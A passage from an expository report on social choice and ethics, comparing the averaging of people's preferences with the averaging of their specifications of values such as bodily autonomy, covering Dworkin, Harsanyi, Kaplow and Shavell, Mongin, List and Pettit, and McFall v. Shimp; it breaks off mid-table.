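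Dworkin's exclusion gives the liberal result in both examples, but it is harder to justify. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. If they were counted, the chance that a person's preferences prevail would depend partly on how much others respect or like him, so the sum would no longer treat people as equals. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, and fails to show equal respect to the person who holds them. Dworkin later said that "double counting" was a summary of his argument, not the argument itself.

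His fuller argument is that a Nazi's preference that Jews' wishes count for less contradicts utilitarianism, which says that everyone's wishes count equally. A utilitarian must think the Nazi's theory false, and cannot be neutral about putting it into practice. Chang finds no strict contradiction, because a utilitarian can think a belief false and still count the preference that comes from it. But the utilitarian would then have to make some people worse off to satisfy preferences based on a theory he rejects, merely because the theory is popular, and would have to spend part of his time polling people about their political views.

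The exclusion also removes preferences that hardly anyone objects to. Dworkin leaves out altruistic external preferences along with hostile ones, so a parent's wish for his children to prosper after his death does not count. He even leaves out preferences about a person's own life that depend on external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who applied this rule would have a reason to push the ascetic to consume more and to stop environmentalists from spending time on recycling.

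Under Chang's amendment, moral and political preferences count when they concern how a person lives her own life, but not when they concern how others live. An environmentalist's wish to recycle counts, but her wish that her neighbour recycle for the sake of his character does not. Ms Pindo Mulla's refusal of blood transfusions counts in full, although her reasons were religious.

*Autonomy consequentialism* bases a theory of what is good on a similar distinction. On this view, the best outcome is the one in which people, taken together, get most of what they want for their own lives. Suppose a young man wants to leave a strict religious community, and everyone in it, out of love, wants him to stay. Their wishes about his life don't count, no matter how many people share them. But if a curse would kill them all when he left, their objection would count, because their wish to survive is about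 their own lives.

That handles the sleeper's case well, but it protects people's bodies less than one might expect. Suppose that pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The five want to go on living as much as he does, so pushing him leaves more people with the futures they want. Accident victims' wish to live is also a preference about their own lives, so if a law requiring blood donation saved enough of them, an autonomy consequentialist could call it a gain for autonomy, despite Ana's objection.

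Defenders of the view reply that societies have strong practical reasons to give people a right against others using their bodies without permission. But Ana's right would then depend on those practical benefits, and she probably thinks of autonomy as a limit on what others may do to her, not something to maximise across the population. People also disagree about what bodily autonomy covers in many other ways.

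### Whether the exclusions rely on an abstract value

Chang acknowledges that his theory is no longer welfarist, because the source of a person's utility matters in it as well as the amount. The political theorist Robert Goodin thought it possible to stay closer to the original idea. He argued that the decision to aggregate preferences already provides reasons to refuse some of them, so a utilitarian who excludes malicious preferences is only following his existing commitments.

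Whether Harsanyi is right to exclude preferences about how other people live depends on why he adds up preferences at all. His rational chooser has an equal chance of being anybody, so she might turn out to be Prude, who cares more about what Lewd reads than about what he reads himself. She would have no reason to leave the stronger of Prude's two preferences out of her calculation. If her choice is the basis of utilitarianism, the exclusion needs some other support.

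Harsanyi justified excluding some preferences by appealing to goodwill, and Dworkin by appealing to equal concern and respect. Equal concern and respect is an abstract value of the kind this report discusses. Dworkin and Hart both accepted it but specified it differently, disagreeing about whether it requires us to exclude external preferences or to count them.

The line between a person's own life and other people's lives also has to be specified. Suppose the man who sleeps on his back snores, and his wife wants him to turn over so that she can sleep. Her preference is about both his position and her own sleep. Most people would count her preference but not the neighbour's. To explain why, they have to specify which effects on others make a man's sleeping position someone else's business. Chang notes that Dworkin never defines a "good". If it included the satisfaction of any wish, Prude's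 wish that Lewd not read would become a personal preference.

A preference utilitarian who excludes nosy preferences therefore relies on somebody's specification of a value close to autonomy. He could use his own, or he could ask everyone which preferences count as nosy and average the answers, which is the rival method on a small scale. His theory would still differ from averaging specifications, because once he has excluded the nosy preferences, the strength of the remaining ones settles everything, including whether the accident victims' wish to live outweighs Ana's wish to keep her blood.

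### Waiving a right

The philosopher Allan Gibbard left everyone's preferences as they were but let people waive their rights. Prude and Lewd can then make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, which both prefer to what would happen if each insisted on his right. Gibbard thought a believer in liberty would normally want adults to be free to make such bargains.

Sen objected that on Gibbard's scheme personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle. Chang answers that the external preference overrides only a personal preference of the same man, who cares more about the external one. Sen also doubted that the contract would work, since Lewd could hardly check that Prude was really reading. That is a good practical objection, but it doesn't show that the exchange would be bad if it could happen.

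Sen's other reply was that Lewd might refuse to trade because he believes in minding his own business, even though he would be happier if Prude read. In this report, a preference takes everything into account, including such beliefs. If Lewd refuses on principle, he doesn't prefer "Prude reads", so the preference isn't unanimous and the Pareto principle doesn't apply. For the same reason, one committed liberal in a community can prevent the conflict, as long as he always prefers the liberal outcome and wants that preference to count.

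The economists Hillinger and Lapham suggested a much weaker idea of liberty, with no presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect the welfare of others. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this idea an "empty box" because it would protect a person only when nobody objected to what he was doing. Gibbard's rights protect a person even when others object, because only the person who holds a right can waive it, so the sleeper keeps his right however many neighbours object.

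Gibbard thus makes liberty compatible with the Pareto principle, at least in Sen's case. But his solution doesn't help defend averaging preferences, because people must have rights before they can waive them, and summing utilities doesn't give them any.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

The objections so far have mostly been to counting only preferences. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue formally against counting anything else. They claim that an evaluation that gives any weight to something besides individuals' utilities will sometimes rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. Their targets include the principles that punishment should fit the crime and that rewards should depend on merit. The argument applies equally to bodily autonomy if we give it weight beyond its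 effect on people's utilities.

Suppose three people would each have a utility of 10 if blood donation were voluntary, and also 10 under a compulsory scheme that compensated them just enough. These utilities already include how each person feels about autonomy. An official adds up the utilities and gives the voluntary scheme 3 extra points for respecting autonomy, so it scores 33 against 30. Now suppose the compulsory scheme is slightly cheaper to run, and sharing the savings raises each person's utility under it to 10.5. Its score rises to 31.5, but the official still chooses the voluntary scheme, even though all three people prefer the compulsory one.

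The general proof has the same steps. Let W be the evaluation, which assigns a number to every complete description of the world.

1. If W depends on something besides utilities, there must be two worlds, a and b, in which everybody has the same utility but W(a) is greater than W(b).
2. Make a third world, c, by starting from b and giving everyone a little more of some good that they all want.
3. Everyone is better off in c than in b, and therefore better off in c than in a.
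4. If the extra amount is small enough, W(c) is only slightly greater than W(b), so W(a) is still greater than W(c).
5. W therefore ranks a above c, though everyone prefers c.

Step 4 assumes *continuity*, meaning that a small enough increase in the good can raise W by as little as we like. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, call this a minimal assumption. They say that denying it means that saving even a billionth of a cent per person in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. They add that their proof still holds if a unit of cost savings can outweigh a trillion units of unfairness, as long as there is some limit. A theory that escapes the proof must give fairness even less weight than that, and they doubt that anyone who takes fairness seriously would want to.

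Kaplow and Shavell also have a simpler argument that doesn't need continuity. Suppose everyone's situation is the same. For instance, every driver is equally likely to injure someone and to suffer an injury. If we choose rule A because it is fairer, even though total wellbeing would be higher under rule B, everyone is worse off by the same amount. They think such cases are especially important because applying moral tests like the Golden Rule involves imagining ourselves in a position like everyone else's.

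### Chang's reply

Chang accepts the proof but denies that a reasonable theory of fairness has to be continuous. He extends Gibbard's idea by giving everyone a right to the fairest option, which they can waive only if all agree. In outline, society would decide as follows:

1. Find the fairest option, by whatever standard of fairness one holds.
2. If there is no other option that everyone prefers to it, choose it.
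3. Otherwise, keep only the options that everyone prefers to it, and start again with those.

Chang applies this to Prude and Lewd, adding that society must also divide a sum of money between them and that Lewd wants Prude to be poor. His standard of fairness counts only personal preferences, so it favours letting Lewd read and splitting the money equally. Both men would prefer that Prude read instead, with the money still split equally, so society chooses that. Adding up all their preferences would also make Prude read, but it would give Lewd more than half the money to satisfy his malice. Chang's procedure prevents this by letting Prude veto any option that leaves him worse off than the fair one.

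This procedure never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, yet it uses information besides utilities. It escapes the proof because it isn't continuous. Once everyone is even a penny better off under the compulsory scheme than under the voluntary one, the procedure switches to ranking the compulsory scheme higher. Kaplow and Shavell describe a reform that makes everybody better off, one person by only a penny, and a second reform that is the same except that it leaves this person a penny worse off. They find it strange that fairness should be irrelevant to the first reform and decisive for the second. Chang replies that the two are different in kind, because only the second requires someone to accept a loss for the sake of others, so we need to know whether their reasons justify it.

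He gives a similar answer to the charge that pennies could outweigh any unfairness. In his rejoinder, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), he says that costs override fairness only when everyone agrees to waive it. He points out that some purely welfarist theories also violate continuity, such as the rule that ranks options by how the worst-off person fares and breaks ties by how the next worst-off fares.

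This seems to me the better side of the argument about continuity, but Chang's procedure has another problem: the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. If the book is in a language Lewd can't read, the choice is between Prude reading it and no one reading it, and Prude may choose not to read it. If Lewd then finds a dictionary, Lewd reading the book becomes a third option. Prude would rather read the book himself than let that happen, so he ends up reading it, even though Lewd never uses the dictionary.

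Kaplow and Shavell call such violations of independence absurd. Chang thinks we should expect them if people can bargain with their rights, since what a person will give up depends on what others could otherwise do. A utilitarian who equalises ranges has little ground to object, because their method violates independence too. In the earlier blood-donation example, adding a compulsory kidney law that nobody wanted changed the ranking of the other two options.

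A later exchange narrowed the disagreement. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, accepted that the result holds for a single society whose members have fixed preferences. But they noted that social choice theorists usually use "welfarism" for a stronger claim, that the same method of combining utilities must apply whatever preferences people have. Deriving this from the Pareto principle takes further assumptions, including independence. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply under the same title, agreed, but said it didn't affect their purpose, because the principles they were attacking already depend on more than utilities within a single society.

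The theorem applies to averaging specifications in the form set out earlier. This method multiplies mean weights by mean scores and adds the results, so it is continuous whenever small changes in an option make small changes in people's scores. It can therefore recommend one option when everyone prefers another. Its defenders could accept this, as Sen did, or add Chang's procedure and let people unanimously waive the result. That would reintroduce preferences at the last step, much as excluding nosy preferences brought an abstract value into preference utilitarianism.

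In a large population the addition would rarely change anything. Chang argues that at least one person will nearly always prefer the fair option, if only because he believes in the principle behind it. Kaplow and Shavell accept that the Pareto principle may not directly decide most real policies, but their claim is about which principles a person can consistently hold, and a single possible case is enough to support it. How much such a case should trouble us also depends on why everyone agrees. Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd and Lewd wants to see Prude squirm, so they agree for opposed reasons.

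## Duellists and judges: agreeing on a verdict for different reasons

Averaging preferences accepts an agreement like the one between Prude and Lewd whatever their reasons for it. The main formal argument for the method, a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, rests on a condition about agreement that looks almost too weak to dispute.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding-up for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi gave an argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem is about lotteries, which lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has three assumptions:

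- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- Society ranks lotteries in the same way, with a utility function of its own.
- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good for society.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, give or take a constant.

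An example with two patients shows why the utilities are added. Treatment is worth 4 to each of them and going without is worth 0. A doctor could toss a coin to decide which one to treat, or toss a coin to decide whether to treat both or neither. Each patient has an expected utility of 2 either way, so both are indifferent, and the two tosses must be equally good for society. If treating neither has a social utility of 0, treating both must be worth as much as treating the first alone plus treating the second alone. Someone who cares about equality might object to ranking the tosses equally, because only the second guarantees that the patients end up equally well off.

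*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) proves the general result using a table with a row of utilities for each person and a column for each option.

1. Look for a column that the others determine, as "treat both" equals "treat the first" plus "treat the second" minus "treat neither".
2. For any such option, construct two lotteries between which everyone is indifferent, like the two coin tosses. Society must be indifferent too, and this fixes its utility for the option.
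3. Set that column aside and repeat until no column depends on the others.
4. Some weighted sum of the rows, plus a constant, will now match whatever utilities society gives the remaining options. By step 2, the same weights work for the options set aside.

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later writers corrected. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if society violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

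The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They could even be negative unless we also assume that an option is better when someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds an impartiality condition, under which it makes no difference who has which utility. Peitler and Schlag add conditions that lead to equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier.

Harsanyi took utility to measure wellbeing, which Broome calls an important bone of contention. Someone who dislikes risk may turn down a fair gamble on their own wellbeing, and their utility then rises more slowly than their wellbeing. Adding up such utilities is therefore not the same as adding up wellbeing.

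The theorem is a problem for anyone who averages specifications. That method can satisfy the first two assumptions, since it can score a lottery by the average of its outcomes' scores. So unless its results match a weighted sum of people's utilities, it must violate Pareto indifference in some cases. Defenders of the method have to explain why society may sometimes depart from what everyone thinks.

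### The duel

Harsanyi assumed that everybody agrees about the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, ask what happens when people don't. In their example, two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn in which the loser will die, though either can still back down.

| | First man wins | No duel | Second man wins |
|---|---|---|---|
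| First man's utility | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Second man's utility | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Each man thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At 85%, his expected utility from the duel is (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × −5) = +0.10, so both prefer to fight. But their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is overconfident.

Averaging the men's preferences favours the duel, with a score of +0.10. Averaging their utilities and their beliefs separately gives it a score of −2 whatever the odds, because one man's death always outweighs the other's victory.

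Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that this proves the duel wrong. They propose that unanimity should bind society only when everyone agrees on how likely each option's outcomes are. They prove that a society meets this condition if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. This theorem supports averaging beliefs and tastes separately. By contrast, when people disagree about both, the weaker form of the unrestricted Pareto principle forces a society that maximises expected utility to copy one person's beliefs or one person's utilities, and no such society can satisfy the stronger form.

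In 1968, the decision analyst Howard Raiffa described a similar conflict among expert advisers. Every expert may prefer option a to option b, even though b has the higher expected utility when calculated from the experts' average utilities and probabilities. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

A preference utilitarian who idealises preferences, as Harsanyi did, can agree about the duel, because at least one of these men would back down if he knew the true odds. The example therefore counts against adding up people's actual preferences, but not against Harsanyi's version of the theory.

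### Spurious unanimity

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin extended the objection to cases in which nobody has made a mistake. He uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on a preference but not on the reasons for it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997, Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions that could have a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening a way of life they love. Mongin thinks the international organisation that would pay for the bridge should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

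He argues that an observer who judges for society needs reasons. A preference alone isn't a reason, since it may reflect only a taste, so the observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences. In this case those reasons conflict, and the Pareto principle doesn't determine which to accept. The observer may still decide to build the bridge, but only by siding with one of the groups.

Mongin then removes the uncertainty, so everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life easier for the poor. The "cynics" welcome the end of the traditional way of life but regret that the poor will be better off, because they expect better-off people to demand more political power. The "sentimentalists" have the opposite reactions. Each group cares more about the effect it likes, so both support the bridge.

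This version is less convincing because every group knows what it will get and gets it, whereas in the first version at least one group will be disappointed. A preference utilitarian can also reject Mongin's premise, because under preference utilitarianism people's desire for the bridge is itself a reason to build it.

Mongin also distinguishes preferring something together from deciding it together. If the country votes unanimously for the bridge, the vote has democratic authority, and he doesn't think spurious agreement removes that authority. But he denies that the shared preference shows the bridge is good for the country.

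### Two supporters of an organ donation law

The cynics and the sentimentalists differ over which effects are good. People can also differ over what a value requires. In an invented example, a proposed law would let doctors take organs from anyone who died without registering an objection. Dan and Eva both judge it by bodily autonomy and respect for the dead.

Dan cares mainly about autonomy. He thinks the law would support it somewhat, because many people who want to donate never sign up. He also thinks that cutting into a body without the family's blessing is gravely disrespectful, but he cares little about respect for the dead. Eva cares mainly about respect for the dead, and thinks that saving a life honours the person who died. She thinks the law is terrible for autonomy, a value she cares little about, because silence is never consent.

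| | Weight on autonomy | Change in autonomy | Weight on respect | Change in respect | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −1 | +0.08 |
| Eva | 0.1 | −1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.08 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.08 |

Dan and Eva both favour the law by 0.08, so averaging preferences accepts it. Averaging specifications gives (0.5 × −0.4) + (0.5 × −0.4) = −0.4 and rejects it. In the blood-donation example, the group was divided and the two methods favoured different sides. Here, averaging specifications rejects a law that everyone favours. It gives Dan's harsh view of what the law does to the dead as much weight as Eva's kinder one, though he hardly cares about that effect. It likewise gives Eva's view of what the law does to autonomy as much weight as Dan's, though she hardly cares about autonomy.

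### Correction or defect?

Suppose that Dan and Eva disagree only about facts. Dan thinks that people who stay silent are nearly all willing donors, and Eva thinks that most of them have never heard of the law. Dan expects bereaved families to be horrified, while Eva expects them to be comforted. Surveys could settle both questions, and would leave them with these preferences:

| Who is right | Dan | Eva |
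|---|---|---|
| Dan on autonomy, Eva on respect | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Dan on both | +0.08 | −0.88 |
| Eva on both | −0.88 | +0.08 |
| Eva on autonomy, Dan on respect | −1 | −1 |

They still agree to support the law only in the first row, where each is right about the value they care about more. If each thought the other equally likely to be right, both would expect the law to lower both values by 0.4 and would oppose it. Averaging specifications gives the answer they would reach themselves if they took each other seriously, so overruling them looks like a correction.

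Now suppose they agree on all the facts. Eva accepts that nearly all the silent people are willing donors but still says silence isn't consent, so no survey would change her mind. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, say that people commonly accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but that a trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody is mistaken. They would respect a unanimous preference only if some single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone.

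The duel fails this test because no single probability would make both men want to fight. The first man would want to fight only if his chance of winning were above 5/6, and the second only if the first man's chance were below 1/6. But if we apply the test to specifications, Dan and Eva pass. Anyone who accepted Dan's view of autonomy and Eva's view of respect would favour the law, whatever weight they gave each value. Averaging specifications overrules Dan and Eva, so it violates even this weakened form of the Pareto principle.

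Whether that is a defect depends on whether a specification can be mistaken. If it can, Eva may have noticed something about consent that Dan has missed, even though she cares less about it, and counting her view in full could improve the verdict. If it can't, a ministry that rejects the law because of an average reading that neither of them holds denies both of them what they want, and it is hard to see what mistake it would be correcting.

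Even in factual disputes, averaging is a crude way to correct people. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and few white ones, say one white ball in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 10%, and the average is 10%. But two white balls were drawn, so the number is even. An observer who knows the set-up can work this out, as can the two people if they hear each other's answers, because only someone who had drawn white would give such a low answer.

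*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's restricted condition. The condition can require society to follow a shared preference that everyone would give up if they pooled their private information. A ministry that wants to average specifications has a similar reason to let Dan and Eva explain their readings to each other first.

### Three judges

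Courts face a yes-or-no version of the problem. Three judges have to decide whether a hospital violated a patient's autonomy by operating on her. They agree that it did if and only if she hadn't consented and there was no emergency.

| | She did not consent | There was no emergency | The hospital violated her autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
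| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In *premise-based* voting, the court votes separately on consent and on the emergency, then applies the test to the results, and the hospital loses. In *conclusion-based* voting, each judge applies the test individually and the court counts the verdicts, so the hospital wins. Premise-based voting resembles averaging specifications, and conclusion-based voting resembles averaging preferences.

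Legal scholars noticed the pattern in real multi-judge courts and named it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. They call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

Premise-based voting can overrule a unanimous group. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Each would give it up only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the guard. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so under premise-based voting the group buys the guard. Mongin (2008) likens the impossibility theorems about such cases to spurious unanimity, and blames the requirement that a group accept whatever all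 its members accept.

### List and Pettit's theorem

The trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit considered every procedure that turns individual yes-or-no judgments into group judgments, where the questions include at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its denial. They proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: it works for any combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's are rational.
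- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality*: the group judges every question, doesn't contradict itself and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The case of the three judges shows why. Let P be "she did not consent" and Q "there was no emergency". P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so under anonymity and systematicity the court must treat all three alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must accept "P and Q", because it has to judge every question, but "P and Q" implies P, which it has rejected. Similar examples work for groups of any other size.

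A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions. If its members talk until their views converge enough, majority voting will give consistent results. Their views have converged enough if the group has an odd number of members who can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are to one side of all those who say no. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's views are as consistent as that person's. The three judges can't form such a line, because the only one who finds a violation would have to stand between the other two, who both find none.

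The group could also give one person the power to settle such conflicts, or accept only propositions that a very large majority supports. With three questions, that majority would have to be larger than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. The court would then accept neither premise and wouldn't decide whether the hospital had violated the patient's autonomy, but a court has to decide the case.

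Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because the group votes on some questions and deduces the answers to others. It works only if people agree about which questions come first, and List and Pettit point out that they often don't. One judge may think an emergency affects whether the hospital was justified, but not whether it violated the patient's autonomy. Another may be surer that the hospital did nothing wrong than she is of either premise, and work out her view of the premises from that conclusion.

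Premise-based voting also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge 1 thinks there was an emergency and wants the hospital to win. If he insincerely votes that the patient consented, he removes the majority for non-consent and the hospital wins. He would gain nothing by lying in a vote on the conclusion.

### Which procedure gets more verdicts right?

If the questions have correct answers, we can compare the procedures by how often they reach the right verdict. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right about a given premise 78.4% of the time. (The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more and more reliable as a group grows, if each member is right more often than not.) The chances of a correct verdict are as follows:

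| What really happened | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| No consent and no emergency: a violation | 61% | 49% |
| Only one premise true: no violation | 83% | 89% |
| Neither premise true: no violation | 95% | 98% |

Premise-based voting is better at detecting violations, and conclusion-based voting is better at clearing innocent hospitals. A judge has to be right about both premises to find a real violation, which happens only 49% of the time. But a judge can clear an innocent hospital for the wrong reason. For example, if the patient didn't consent and there was an emergency, a judge who gets both facts wrong still reaches the right verdict. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, each procedure is right in about 81% of cases.

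With 101 judges, however, premise-based voting would be right nearly every time, whatever the facts of the case. Conclusion-based voting would detect a real violation only about 42% of the time, and adding more judges would lower that rate. More judges would help only if each were right about both premises more than half the time, which requires about 71% reliability on each premise.

These results favour premise-based voting in large groups that want to detect violations, provided that errors are independent and the questions being voted on have correct answers. Whether the patient was bleeding to death has a correct answer, but it is less clear that whether a nod counts as consent does. If it doesn't, a judge can't be 70% reliable about it.

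Groups also have to combine judgments made at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, it has to fit its answer to the earlier decisions or revise them. Earlier rulings constrain a court in a similar way. Suppose a court has ruled that operating without consent is a violation unless there is an emergency. If it then finds that there was neither consent nor an emergency but clears the hospital anyway, other hospitals won't know what the rule is.

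## Bodily autonomy in medicine and law: turning an abstract value into rules

Hospitals need rules because they can't take every refusal of treatment to a court or a poll. A doctor can't tell from "my body, my choice" whether a card in a patient's wallet counts as a choice, or whether a mother may choose for her baby. Medical ethicists and judges have spent decades turning bodily autonomy into rules. Their work shows what kind of rules people would have to write if a ministry asked them to specify the value, and where averaging their answers could go wrong.

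### Deducing, balancing and specifying

The best-known list of values in medicine comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The four principles are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and justice. Philosophers call this approach principlism. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp traces the principles to a "common morality" that all reasonable people share, and says they are too abstract to have much practical content by themselves.

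Suppose a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help her. Doctors could deduce that they should not treat her, because they should respect autonomy and her refusal is autonomous. But they could deduce just as directly from beneficence that they should treat her.

They could instead *balance* the two principles, leaving both as they are and judging which matters more in this case. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought of moral duties this way, and held that an outweighed duty still counts for something, so doctors who rightly accept the refusal have still failed to do some good. Henry Richardson objected that balancing relies too much on intuition. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes his complaint about "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding".

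Richardson's alternative, published in 1990, was to make the principles more specific until they no longer conflict. Doctors might narrow autonomy to "respect refusals by competent patients", and beneficence to "give treatment that is likely to help, if the patient accepts it or can't decide". Both norms then lead to the same decision for this patient and others like her. Richardson accepted that specification could not remove every conflict.

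He also set conditions on what counts as specifying a norm:

1. Whatever satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one, if we read both as having no exceptions. Richardson calls this extensional narrowing.
2. The new norm must add substance, such as who, when, why or by what means. It isn't enough to change "always" to "sometimes" or to create an exception.
3. The additions must be relevant to the original norm.

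Beauchamp and Childress's textbook gives the example of a rule that doctors should follow a patient's advance directive when it is clear and relevant. An advance directive is a document stating what treatment someone would want if she could no longer decide. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) points out that the rule probably fails the first condition. A patient may change her mind while still competent but never amend the directive. Doctors who followed it would then satisfy the rule without respecting her autonomy. The rule needs a further clause requiring that the directive still express what she wants. The European court's ruling about Ms Pindo Mulla contains a similar clause.

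Children need a different rule, and in Beauchamp's version doctors should respect parents' refusal of treatment unless it amounts to abuse or neglect, or violates a right of the child. Jehovah's Witnesses therefore can't refuse blood that their child needs. Courts have sometimes treated adults similarly. In the 1960s a US appeals court allowed emergency transfusions for a Mrs Jones, who was 25 and had a baby, despite her religious objection. Stone, in *The Neglected Person and the State*, protested that this made an adult citizen "little more than a ward of the state".

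### Weighing that the rule hides

*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* argues that Beauchamp's rule about parents depends on weighing that was done earlier and left out of the rule. The case is easy when a child will die without a safe treatment. But if the treatment is risky or would probably achieve little, doctors need to know how much weight the parents' say was given, which the rule doesn't state. Beauchamp and Childress agree that specification doesn't always remove the need for balancing. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) goes further, arguing that both specifying and balancing require a theory of what is good and bad for people, which principlism lacks.

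This creates a problem for anyone who averages specifications, because that method asks for weights separately. If people have already trimmed their account of autonomy to make room for saving lives, then lives count twice. Suppose Ben and Carla, considering autonomy alone, would have scored the compulsory blood-donation law at −0.6. They reported −0.1 only because the law saves so many people. With −0.6 from each of them, the mean specification becomes −0.733 and the result is

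(0.467 × −0.733) + (0.533 × 0.45) = −0.102.

The ministry would now reject the law. A questionnaire therefore has to ask how the law affects autonomy before anyone weighs autonomy against other values, and ordinary respondents may find that hard.

Richardson expected practitioners and theorists to build up a set of norms together, each improving on the others' work. He didn't propose averaging. Beauchamp says that a specified principle is acceptable if it makes the whole system of norms more coherent. An average of many people's specifications won't necessarily do that.

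### McFall v. Shimp

In 1978 Robert McFall, who had a rare bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to order his cousin David Shimp, the only suitable donor found, to give him marrow. According to Quimbee's *McFall v. Shimp*, Shimp was worried about the anaesthetic, lasting pain, and whether chemicals at his work had damaged his body's ability to replace the marrow. McFall's side could find no precedent, so they relied on an English statute almost 700 years old.

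The judge ruled against McFall. In his opinion, available as Counsel Stack's *McFall v. Shimp*, he called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible". But the common law doesn't require one person to rescue another, and the judge thought this rule was essential to a free society, which exists to protect individuals from being "invaded and hurt by another". He added that if a court could order this operation, he couldn't imagine where the line would be drawn.

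The judge thought that Shimp should give McFall the marrow, but also that respect for Shimp's body required the court to leave the choice to him. A pollster could easily mistake one view for the other. McFall's wish to live was surely stronger than Shimp's wish to avoid an operation, so adding up the two men's preferences favours taking the marrow. Including most onlookers' preferences would probably strengthen that result.

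A preference utilitarian could still side with the judge, because people might live in fear of court-ordered operations and relatives might stop coming forward for tests. But the judge would presumably have objected even if nobody else had heard about the case.

His claim that there would be no limits is less convincing, because US courts do limit what the state may take from people's bodies. In 1952 the Supreme Court threw out evidence that police had obtained by having a suspect's stomach emptied by force. The Court wrote that this was conduct that "shocks the conscience" (opinion reprinted by Oregon State University). Yet in 1966 it let police take a blood sample from a drunk-driving suspect who objected.

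In a later case that fell between the two, summarised by FindLaw, a Virginia court ordered surgery to recover a bullet from a suspect's body. X-rays then showed the bullet was much deeper than doctors had thought, and the surgeon wanted to use a general anaesthetic. The Supreme Court held that the operation would be unreasonable. So a court that allows a blood test doesn't have to allow an operation. But judges who draw the line based on the seriousness of the intrusion are closer to Ben and Carla, who compared giving blood to jury service, than to Ana.

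### The same words, different lines

People appeal to bodily autonomy on other issues, including abortion, vaccination and the sale of kidneys, but they may not mean the same thing by it. Here are three possible readings and what each would rule out if autonomy were the state's only consideration.

| Reading | Taking marrow by force | Banning abortion | Fining people who refuse a vaccine | Banning kidney sales |
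|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may touch my body without my consent | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| I have full control over my own body | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
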